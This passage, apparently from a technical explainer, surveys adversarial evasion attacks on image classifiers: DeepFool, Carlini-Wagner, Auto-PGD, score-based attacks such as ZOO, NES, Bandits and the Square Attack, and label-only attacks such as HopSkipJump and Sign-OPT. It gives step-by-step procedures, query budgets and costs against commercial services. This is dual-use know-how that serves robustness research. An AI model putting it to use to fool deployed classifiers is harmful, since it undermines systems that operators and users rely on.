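DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves just far enough to reach the decision boundary of that linear approximation. In the example above, the margin starts at 1 with a slope of −5, so the first step is 1/5 = 0.2. At δ = 0.2 the margin is still 0.2 and the slope is −3, so DeepFool adds 0.2/3, or about 0.067. One more step brings δ to 0.276, almost exactly where the margin reaches zero.

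With many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class and moves towards the nearest. This requires a separate gradient for each class it considers. It needs few steps because it stops as soon as the label changes, but the boundary point it reaches may not be the closest, and it does not search for a closer one.

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 keeps looking. The difficulty is that a label either changes or doesn't, so the condition "the classifier is wrong" has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty. In the untargeted ℓ2 form, the attacker minimises

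‖δ‖² + c · max(correct logit − highest other logit, −κ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change, c is the weight on the penalty, and κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be. With κ = 0, the penalty disappears once the label is about to flip, and then only the size of the change matters.

The result depends on the weight c. In the worked example, c = 0.1 makes the penalty too weak, so the minimum is at δ = 0.17, where the margin is still 0.31 and the attack fails. With c = 1, the minimum is at the boundary, δ = 0.276. The right value of c differs between images, so the attacker runs the whole optimisation several times with different values, which takes a lot of computation.

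### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

In PGD the attacker must choose the step size α in advance, and a poor choice can make a weak classifier look robust. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, chooses α during the attack. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the one before.

Auto-PGD halves its step size at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best point found. With 100 steps, the first checkpoint comes after 22 and later ones follow at shorter intervals, so the attack explores widely at first and then refines.

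In the worked example, an attacker moving back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6 in steps of 0.2 would halve the step to 0.1 and reach 0.5 from either point. The attacker still chooses the number of steps and the loss.

### Comparisons at equal computation

New attacks usually look better than old ones in the papers that introduce them, partly because their inventors allow them more computation. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits each of 102 implementations of 20 attacks to 2,000 passes per image. For an attack with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, it divides the passes among ten runs with different budgets to find the smallest one that works.

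An attack's optimality score compares the changes it needs to fool the classifier with the smallest changes that any of the attacks found. Suppose the smallest changes average 0.5, and a change of 2 is enough to fool the classifier on every image. An attack that needs an average change of 0.8 then scores (2 − 0.8) / (2 − 0.5) = 80%, even though its changes are on average 60% larger than the smallest found.

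The table gives ℓ2 scores on two CIFAR-10 networks for the best implementation of each attack. The backward-pass counts are averages for the adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ2 version | 45.5% | 36.0% | 20 |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 56 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 95.5% | 1,000 |
| PGD | 96.1% | 94.9% | 990 |
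| BIM | 97.4% | 95.3% | 990 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9% | 96.0% | 915 |

Attacks gain most from going beyond a single gradient direction. FGSM uses only one and scores poorly, even though the benchmark tries it at many step lengths. DeepFool, which stops early, scores between FGSM and the attacks that use most of the allowance. The differences among those attacks are small. BIM even scores slightly higher than PGD, so PGD's random start brings no visible advantage here.

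The order changes somewhat under the ℓ∞ norm. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, Auto-PGD scores 97.5%, BIM 94.6%, FGSM 62.9%, Carlini-Wagner 62.5% and DeepFool 46.8%. Carlini-Wagner, a strong choice for ℓ2, is therefore a poor one for ℓ∞, at least within this limit.

An attack's software implementation can matter more than its algorithm. BIM scores 95.3% on the adversarially trained network in one library and 23.8%, worse than FGSM, in another. On ImageNet, two versions of Auto-PGD scored 39.1% and 97.0% under ℓ∞. The weaker version used cross-entropy and the stronger one used a loss based on logits, but Cinà and colleagues did not isolate the loss as the cause. They found that nearly all the top attacks set the step length independently of the gradient's size, and that none of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size. Momentum was less common among them.

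Momentum seems more useful when the attacker can take only a few steps. Hou and colleagues compared BIM, PGD and BIM with momentum on three sets of images, using equal computation and up to 20 steps, and BIM with momentum was the strongest. They also found that later steps repeat much of the computation done in earlier ones. The input to one late layer of an undefended ResNet-18 changed by 47% between the first two steps they compared and by only 12% three steps later. Their variant of PGD reuses a layer's previous output when its input has hardly changed, and it beat all three attacks with the same amount of computation.

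*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary of AttackBench, reports that Auto-PGD was among the four attacks that consistently did best, but that it needs more computation, especially on large images, than PDPGD, an attack that searches for the smallest change.

No single attack is best on every image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations of attacks for total limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. At each stage, their procedure added whichever run improved the average score most per pass. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

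For ℓ∞, the resulting combination uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes on random restarts. The first runs of its Auto-PGD variant, one with each of two losses, both stop at 700 passes, or 350 steps, although the rules allowed 1,000. With the same number of passes, the procedure gained more from new starting points than from extending those two runs.

### Is PGD as strong as any gradient attack?

Read literally, the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues does not hold for PGD with a fixed step. Auto-PGD also uses only gradients, and in AttackBench it beats the best version of PGD under ℓ∞ on each of three defended CIFAR-10 networks. Auto-PGD scores 97.8% to PGD's 95.0% on one, 99.0% to 97.3% on another, and 95.8% to 86.6% on a network whose defence works by distorting gradients. On the first two, the gap is small enough to fit the weaker wording that other attacks are not "significantly" better.

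The combinations that Scionis and colleagues built test more broadly whether well-tuned gradient attacks reach about the same limit. They compared them with AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD. Under ℓ∞ at the usual budgets, the 12,000-pass combination left accuracy on the 13 test networks 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did, so the extra variety and computation did not make the attack stronger. Under ℓ2, it left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack did.

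On one ImageNet network, the two attacks were almost equally effective under ℓ∞, with accuracy at 53.9% against AutoAttack and 54.1% against the combination. Under ℓ2, accuracy was 20.3% against AutoAttack but 15.5% against the combination, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for nearly one image in 20.

The conjecture therefore looks sound for ℓ∞, the norm in which Mądry and colleagues ran their restart experiment, and weaker for ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues offer a less favourable explanation for the agreement under ℓ∞, which is that researchers have used that norm so much, in both attacks and defences, that the standard settings are already close to the best these methods can do. Every attack in their combinations also relies on gradients, so none of them would find an adversarial example that gradients cannot lead to.

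## How can an attacker who sees only the classifier's scores find an adversarial input?

FGSM and PGD both need the exact input gradient, which an attacker who sees only scores cannot compute. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to attack without it. The attacker can estimate the gradient from differences between scores and run PGD with the estimate. Alternatively, the attacker can use random search, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without estimating a gradient.

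Both methods work on undefended image classifiers, but they need very different numbers of queries. ZOO, a gradient-estimating attack from 2017, used up to 384,000 queries on each ImageNet photograph. The Square Attack, a random search from 2019, needed 73 queries on average to fool ResNet-50, though under a different kind of limit on the perturbation.

### What the attacker tries to lower

In an untargeted attack, the attacker usually tries to lower the margin, which is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) takes the logarithm of each score before subtracting, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the total. Suppose a small change to the image moves the correct class's score from 0.97 to 0.968 and its nearest rival's from 0.01 to 0.012. The difference between the raw scores falls by only 0.4%, from 0.96 to 0.956,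 but the difference between their logarithms falls by 4%, from 4.57 to 4.39, so the attacker can see the progress more easily.

If a network converts logits to probabilities with softmax, the difference between the logs of two scores equals the difference between the corresponding logits. An attacker who sees unrounded scores can therefore use the same logit-based loss as a white-box attacker.

### Measuring one input value at a time

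The attacker can estimate the gradient one input value at a time, as described earlier. ZOO does this with a central difference, which compares the margin f when the i-th value is higher and lower by a small amount h:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The formula takes two queries per input value instead of one, but its error shrinks with h² instead of h. ZOO uses h = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file cannot store such a small change, so the attacker needs an interface that accepts finer values.

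A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so estimating one full gradient at two queries per value takes 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take more than six million. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, one gradient would have cost about $717 and the 20-step attack about $14,400.

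In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 input values, uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for just those values, and adjusts them. For large images, it searches for a 32 × 32 pixel noise pattern, which has 3,072 values across three colour channels, and enlarges it to cover the whole image. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it looks for a change with a small ℓ2 norm.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on every image tested, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. It fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images in at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. The average change was about three times as large as the white-box attack's.

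Targeted attacks on a large network could take far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make Inception v3 classify it as a grand piano. ZOO, which started with a coarse noise pattern and refined it in stages, first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. Without those stages, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

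### Measuring along random directions

Instead of changing one value at a time, the attacker can change all of them at once in a random pattern u. Ilyas and colleagues do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. Using m random directions, the estimate of the gradient of the loss L is

ĝ = (1/m) · Σ [(L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) / 2σ] · u

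The sum runs over the m directions, the entries of each u come from a normal distribution, and σ sets how far the attacker moves the input along each direction. The part in square brackets is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives every input value a share of that slope, even values that did not affect the loss, which introduces errors. These errors are positive as often as negative, so they average out over many directions.

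An attacker who does not know the three-value gradient used earlier for FGSM, (0.5, −0.02, 0.1), can estimate it by measuring slopes along two directions. Along u = (1, 1, −1), the slope is 0.38, which gives the estimate (0.38, 0.38, −0.38). Along u = (1, −1, 1), the slope is 0.62, which gives (0.62, −0.62, 0.62). The average of the two estimates is (0.5, −0.12, 0.12). Two of the sizes are wrong, but all three signs are right after four queries, while central differences would have taken six. Another pair of directions could have given a wrong sign.

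The patterns in this example contain only +1 and −1, as in simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), the method used in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). The paper also reports early experiments with NES and ZOO's method, and describes the choice among the three as relatively unimportant, because any attack that finds adversarial examples is useful for testing whether a classifier is robust. The choice matters more to an attacker who pays for each query.

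### How good does the estimate have to be?

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs. They took one FGSM step at ε = 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the gradient's true sign for a random 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest. The network still misclassified more than 60% of the images.

The coin tosses mostly cancel, so this step has about one fifth of FGSM's predicted effect on the loss. It is roughly equivalent to an FGSM step of 2.5 brightness levels plus random noise. The result therefore fits the error rate of about 59% that Kurakin and colleagues measured for FGSM at 2 levels.

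Random directions can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. To get a fifth of FGSM's effect on a 224 × 224 image, an attacker who measures input values one at a time must measure a fifth of them, which takes about 60,200 queries. With m random directions and d input values, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about √(m / (m + d)). If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, a step along the signs of the estimate achieves a fraction of FGSM's effect about equal to this similarity. Getting a fifth of the effect then requires about d/24 directions, or about 12,500 queries for the same image.

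Random directions do better here because each one gives the attacker a little information about every input value, which is more useful under an ℓ∞ budget than exact information about a few.

In practice, NES spreads its queries over many small steps. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate on Inception v3, which by the same formula gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.01. The attacker takes a short step, estimates again at the new point, and repeats. The errors in successive estimates tend to cancel, while the correct parts add up.

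With a random target class and ε = 0.05, NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, using a median of 11,550 queries. That is enough for about 231 rough gradient estimates, and about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to compute one full central-difference gradient for an image of that size. At the price quoted above, the attack would have cost about $22 per image.

The attack still works if the classifier returns only its top class and that class's score, but it takes more queries. The attacker cannot see the target class's score until that class is on top, so Ilyas and colleagues start from a photograph of the target class and gradually move it toward the original image while keeping the target class on top. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. They also used the method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying list of labels with scores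 that did not add up to 1. At ε = 0.1, they made it label a photograph of skiers "dog".

### Using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible way to estimate a gradient when the attacker knows nothing about it in advance. But image gradients are partly predictable. The true gradients at successive NES steps point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can treat a small tile of pixels as one.

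Grouping pixels into 4 × 4 tiles reduces a 224 × 224 colour image from 150,528 values to 9,408. If the gradient were constant within each tile, the attacker in the calculation above would need about 800 queries instead of 12,500. Real gradients vary within a tile, so the actual saving is smaller.

The Bandits attack uses both facts. Its name comes from a kind of optimisation in which a player learns only the reward for the action chosen. The attacker keeps a guess at the gradient, with one entry per tile and colour. Each round, the attacker queries the classifier twice, once with a random pattern added to the guess and once with the pattern subtracted. The attacker then shifts the guess towards whichever version raises the loss more, moves the image a little along the guess, and carries the guess over to the next round.

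In an untargeted ℓ∞ test on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and used 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded. Bandits failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117 queries when it succeeded. These averages understate the improvement because Bandits' average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries.

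### The Square Attack, step by step

An attacker who estimates gradients spends most queries on tiny test changes and only then moves the image. In random search, every query tests a change that the attacker might keep. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by ε, choosing at random.
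2. Pick a square at a random position. At the start, it covers 5% of the image, which is about 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.
3. For each colour, choose + or − at random, and set every value in the square to its original value plus or minus ε. Clip any value that leaves the valid range.
4. Submit the result. If the margin is lower than before, keep the change. If not, undo it.
5. Repeat with a new square, and stop when the classifier gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

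With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area of the squares after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. In a 224 × 224 image, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18 and eventually 3. Large squares make fast progress at first, and small ones refine the pattern later, much as Auto-PGD reduces its step size.

Like FGSM, the Square Attack always sets every value exactly ε above or below the original, except where the result is clipped, but it finds a good combination of signs by trial and error.

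### Why squares suit convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, for example 3 × 3 pixels, over the image. Each output depends only on the pixels under the filter, and the attacker can change it most by changing all nine. A square block contains more complete 3 × 3 patches than any other shape of the same area. For an area of 100 pixels, a 10 × 10 square contains 64 complete patches, a 4 × 25 rectangle contains 46, and a 2 × 50 strip contains none.

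Using the same sign throughout the square also helps, because neighbouring gradient entries are often similar. If the gradient is constant across a 50 × 50 square, 2,500 equal changes typically have about 50 times the effect of changes of the same size with random signs, by the same square-root rule as for FGSM.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05. Every version fooled the network on all the images, but the number of queries varied widely.

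| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

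They also proved that, for smooth functions, a random search of this type reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. The proof covers the square version with a random sign for each value, not the faster final version, and does not account for the perturbation budget. A point with a near-zero gradient need not be adversarial, so the evidence for the attack is mainly experimental.

The advantage is smaller on networks that process images differently, such as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the striped start, designed for convolutional networks, is inefficient on a vision transformer. A rival attack, RIBA, had a much lower median number of queries on that network.

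### Query counts on undefended networks

The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The averages and medians cover only successful attacks. SignHunter, a third attack in the comparison, flips the signs of blocks of values, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones, and keeps each flip that helps.

| Network | Attack | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
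|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Inception v3 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
| VGG-16 | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

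The striped start alone fools VGG-16 on at least half of the images. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few difficult images take hundreds or thousands of queries. Bandits does better here on Inception v3 than in its original paper, where it failed on 4.6% of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the original code had selected images without the rescaling the network expects, and corrected this.

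A budget of ε = 0.05 is nearly 13 brightness levels, and people can see the resulting stripes and squares. At 4 levels, where the changes are imperceptible, the Square Attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images, but it needed an average of 652 queries, up from 73, and a median of 213, up from 11. On Inception v3, it failed on 5.4% of images and averaged 1,013 queries.

The Square Attack's lead is also less clear under the ℓ2 norm. On Inception v3 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, it averaged 1,100 queries, while SimBA, a simpler random search, averaged 651. But the Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images and SimBA on 35.5%, so the Square Attack's average includes many harder images. On the images that the Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all solved, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

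### Targeted attacks cost more

Aiming for a chosen class takes many times more queries. In a targeted test on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, each image had a random target class and a limit of 100,000 queries.

| Attack | Untargeted: failures | Untargeted: average queries | Targeted: failures | Targeted: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 7.5% | 25,341 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 1.1% | 8,814 |
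| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 4,584 |

The Square Attack needs on average 23 times as many queries for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones, and the median rises even more, from 24 to 2,859. The attacker also has to use a different loss. If the loss measures only the gap between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes, the class with that highest score keeps changing between iterations. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the changes to the image then tend to cancel out, so they use cross-entropy for the target class, which takes every class's score into account.

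In targeted attacks under ℓ2, the Square Attack failed on a third of attempts and Bandits on about a quarter, so the Square Attack is not the best choice for every goal and norm.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks reportedly achieve good results with a few hundred to a few thousand queries, but many of them change the image in ways that an ℓ∞ budget does not measure. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports 100% success on ImageNet with a limit of 3,500 queries, compared with a limit of 10,000 for the competing attacks. Its attack changes images with distortion filters, and its perturbation limits may differ from those of the other attacks.

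*STROKE* (2026) covers roughly 1% or 2% of the image with thin shapes and reaches high success rates on ResNet-50 within a few thousand queries. One of its two main comparisons uses results for the competing attacks from an earlier paper, so the conditions are not fully matched.

In a more direct comparison on ImageNet, RIBA needed more queries on average than the Square Attack, but significantly fewer on the 5% of images that were hardest to attack.

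An attacker can also use fewer queries by learning something before the attack begins. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes attacks that start from patterns learned on surrogate models or from image-generating models. Many of these attacks need extra training, and the query count does not include that computation.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The attacker first converts the original photograph into a partly noisy code, five steps before the end of noise removal. The attacker then alters this code with a score-based attack such as NES, lets the diffusion model remove some noise, and alters the code again. The result tends to look natural because the diffusion model finishes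 the picture.

The best version of the basic attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% on the original images to 12.1%, using at most 720 queries per image. With 360 queries, it reduced accuracy to 21.3%.

The attacker can also steer the diffusion model towards the class that the classifier scores second highest, which takes one extra query per step. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6.1%, but made the images less natural. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from a reference set, rose from 59.6 to 67.4, compared with 57.8 for the original images.

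The ranking of methods changes in this setting. The adapted Square Attack reduced accuracy to 24.1%, while NES reduced it to 12.6%. Chen and colleagues found that methods which change the whole code at once did best. Squares may lose their advantage because the attacker no longer changes pixels directly. The attack sets no limit on how far any pixel may move, so these figures are not comparable with results at ε = 0.05.

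### What the attacker needs

A score-based attacker does not need to know the classifier's structure, parameters or training data. The scores do not have to be probabilities (those used in the attack on Google Cloud Vision were not), but they must be precise enough to reflect small improvements. Precision matters most for gradient estimation, which compares nearly identical images. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, two such images will often get the same scores, and the estimated slope will be zero. Random search makes larger changes to the image, which are more likely to change the rounded scores.

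Random search also works when the classifier has no usable gradient, because it only compares two margins. The classifier could be a set of decision trees or any other program that returns scores. Because random search doesn't use gradients, it is also useful against defences that distort them.

Tuning an attack on the target uses queries, so it helps if the attack works well without careful tuning. The Square Attack's main setting is the initial size of the squares. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied it from 1.25% to 40% of the image on ResNet-50, and the attack always succeeded, using fewer than 140 queries on average.

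The main practical obstacle is the number of queries the attacker must send to the target, many of them nearly identical. The operator can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. The operator can also alter the scores to mislead both gradient estimation and random search, as Javeri and colleagues propose.

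## What can an attacker do when the classifier returns only a label?

Hiding the scores stops NES, the Square Attack and other score-based methods, but not evasion altogether. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can start from any input the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The first such attack that worked on ImageNet networks, in 2017, used about 1.2 million queries per image to find a very small change. In 2026, an attack that stops once the change is within ε = 0.05 needed a median of 39 queries on ResNet-50.

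### Why a label gives no slope

In the one-value example used earlier for PGD, the margin is m(δ) = 1 − 5δ + 5δ². An attacker who can see scores and raises δ from 0 to 0.01 sees the margin fall from 1 to about 0.95, and knows to keep going. An attacker who sees only the label gets the correct class both times and can't tell whether the step helped. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) identifies the label's sudden jump at the decision boundary as the central difficulty of label-only attacks.

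An attacker who knows one perturbation that produces a wrong label can still locate the boundary by binary search. Suppose δ = 0.5 gives a wrong label. The attacker tries the midpoint, 0.25, and gets the correct label, so the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Trying 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125 gives wrong labels, and 0.265625 gives the correct one. After these five queries, the attacker knows the boundary lies between 0.266 and 0.281 (the exact value is 0.276), and each further query halves that interval.

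### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack. An untargeted attack starts from an image of random pixel values, redrawn until the classifier gives a label other than the original's. A targeted attack starts from any image of the target class. The attacker then repeats three operations:

1. Move the image a short distance in a random direction, adjusted so that it stays equally far from the original.
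2. Move it slightly towards the original.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new image if it still has a wrong label (or the target label), and otherwise return to the previous one.

The attacker also tests some sideways moves on their own to tune their length. If the boundary is nearly flat over that length, about half of these moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too sharply for moves of that length, so the attacker shortens them. The attacker tunes the inward move in a similar way, and the attack has converged when that move has shrunk almost to zero.

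On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. An attack using only labels could therefore match white-box attacks on the size of the change, but it needed far more passes through the model. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries quoted earlier for a commercial classifier, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900.

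Many of those queries go on refinements that people cannot see. In one targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

The attack chooses its directions at random. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2019) made it more efficient by favouring certain image frequencies and regions, and by using gradients from a surrogate model.

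### HopSkipJump in three stages

When a move fails in the Boundary Attack, the attacker discards it. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use failures as well, because a probe that returns the correct label shows which way not to go. Each round has three stages:

1. Binary search. The attacker searches along the line between the current image and the original for a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
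2. Direction estimate. From that point, the attacker sends B probes, each a tiny distance away in a random direction u, and averages the directions, counting a probe as +1 if its label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
3. Step. The attacker moves along the estimated direction, further into the wrong region. In round t, the first step tried is the current distance from the original divided by √t. If the label turns out to be correct, the attacker halves the step and tries again until the label is wrong.

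For the second stage, suppose that the rival class's lead is zero at the boundary point and has the gradient (0.5, −0.02, 0.1), the numbers used earlier for FGSM. Small probes along (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1) both raise the lead, so both get the wrong label, and the average of the two directions is (1, 0, 0). The attacker has found the most important input value but learned nothing about the other two, because the attacker sees only the labels and not the slopes, which were 0.38 and 0.62. Chen and colleagues proved that, when directions are drawn uniformly from all directions, the average points along the true gradient as the probes become shorter.

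Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label usually comes up more often than the other. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average label value from each probe's value.

The third stage moves the image away from the boundary so that the next binary search can reach a point closer to the original. In a simple example, the boundary is flat and lies one unit above the original, with wrong labels above it. The current image sits on the boundary three units to the side, 3.16 from the original. The attacker moves it straight up by 3.16, and the line back to the original now crosses the boundary only 0.72 units to the side, at a distance of 1.23. Another round reduces the distance to 1.07, close to the minimum of 1.

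The second stage uses most of the queries. Chen and colleagues use 100√t probes in round t, so the first four rounds take 100, 141, 173 and 200 probes, about 615 in all. On a CIFAR-10 image under the ℓ2 norm, their precision setting requires 18 queries per binary search, which adds 72 over four rounds. Each step tried in the third stage takes one more query. An attacker can therefore complete about five rounds with 1,000 queries.

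The probes in a round don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them together. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes, and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours.

### Opt and Sign-OPT

Opt, published in 2019, searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. For any direction v, let g(v) be the distance from the original image to the first wrong label along v, which the attacker can measure by binary search. Unlike the label, g(v) usually changes smoothly with v, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of g by comparing its values at nearby directions, as in a score-based attack. But each value requires a whole binary search.

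Sign-OPT, published in 2020, avoids most of those searches. To check whether a slightly different direction is better, the attacker queries the point at the current distance along it. A wrong label means the boundary is nearer in the new direction, and a correct label means it is further away. One query thus gives the sign of the change in distance but not its size. The attacker typically combines the signs from 200 random directions before changing direction.

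### How small the change becomes

The table gives the median ℓ2 changes that Chen and colleagues measured on a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
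| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

A change of 0.56 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about 2.6 brightness levels per colour value, and a change of 2.78 is about 13. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's targeted attack needs a larger change after 20,000 queries than its untargeted attack does after 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack can get stuck because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

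Every image that these attacks keep already fools the classifier, so their success rate is meaningful only with a stated limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, it would be 100% from the start. For untargeted HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the median ℓ∞ change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. With 1,000 queries, the attack therefore succeeded on fewer than half of the images at a limit of ε = 0.05 and on more than half at ε = 0.06.

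The number of queries a label-only attack needs should be read alongside how much it changes the image. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) write that SurFree, a label-only attack from 2020, can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. But Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested SurFree on the ImageNet network Inception v4 in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, and found that the average ℓ2 change after 2,000 queries was still 38.5, or about 19 levels per colour value on the 0–255 scale.

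### Later attacks under ℓ2

Xu and colleagues' own attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It estimates the gradient at the direction its recent steps are leading towards. The table below gives average ℓ2 changes on Inception v4, which are not comparable with the medians in the table above.

| Attack | Additional help | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
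|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| GeoDA | None | 20.12 | 9.69 | not tested |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| QEBA | Smaller search space | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Smaller search space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT | Two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

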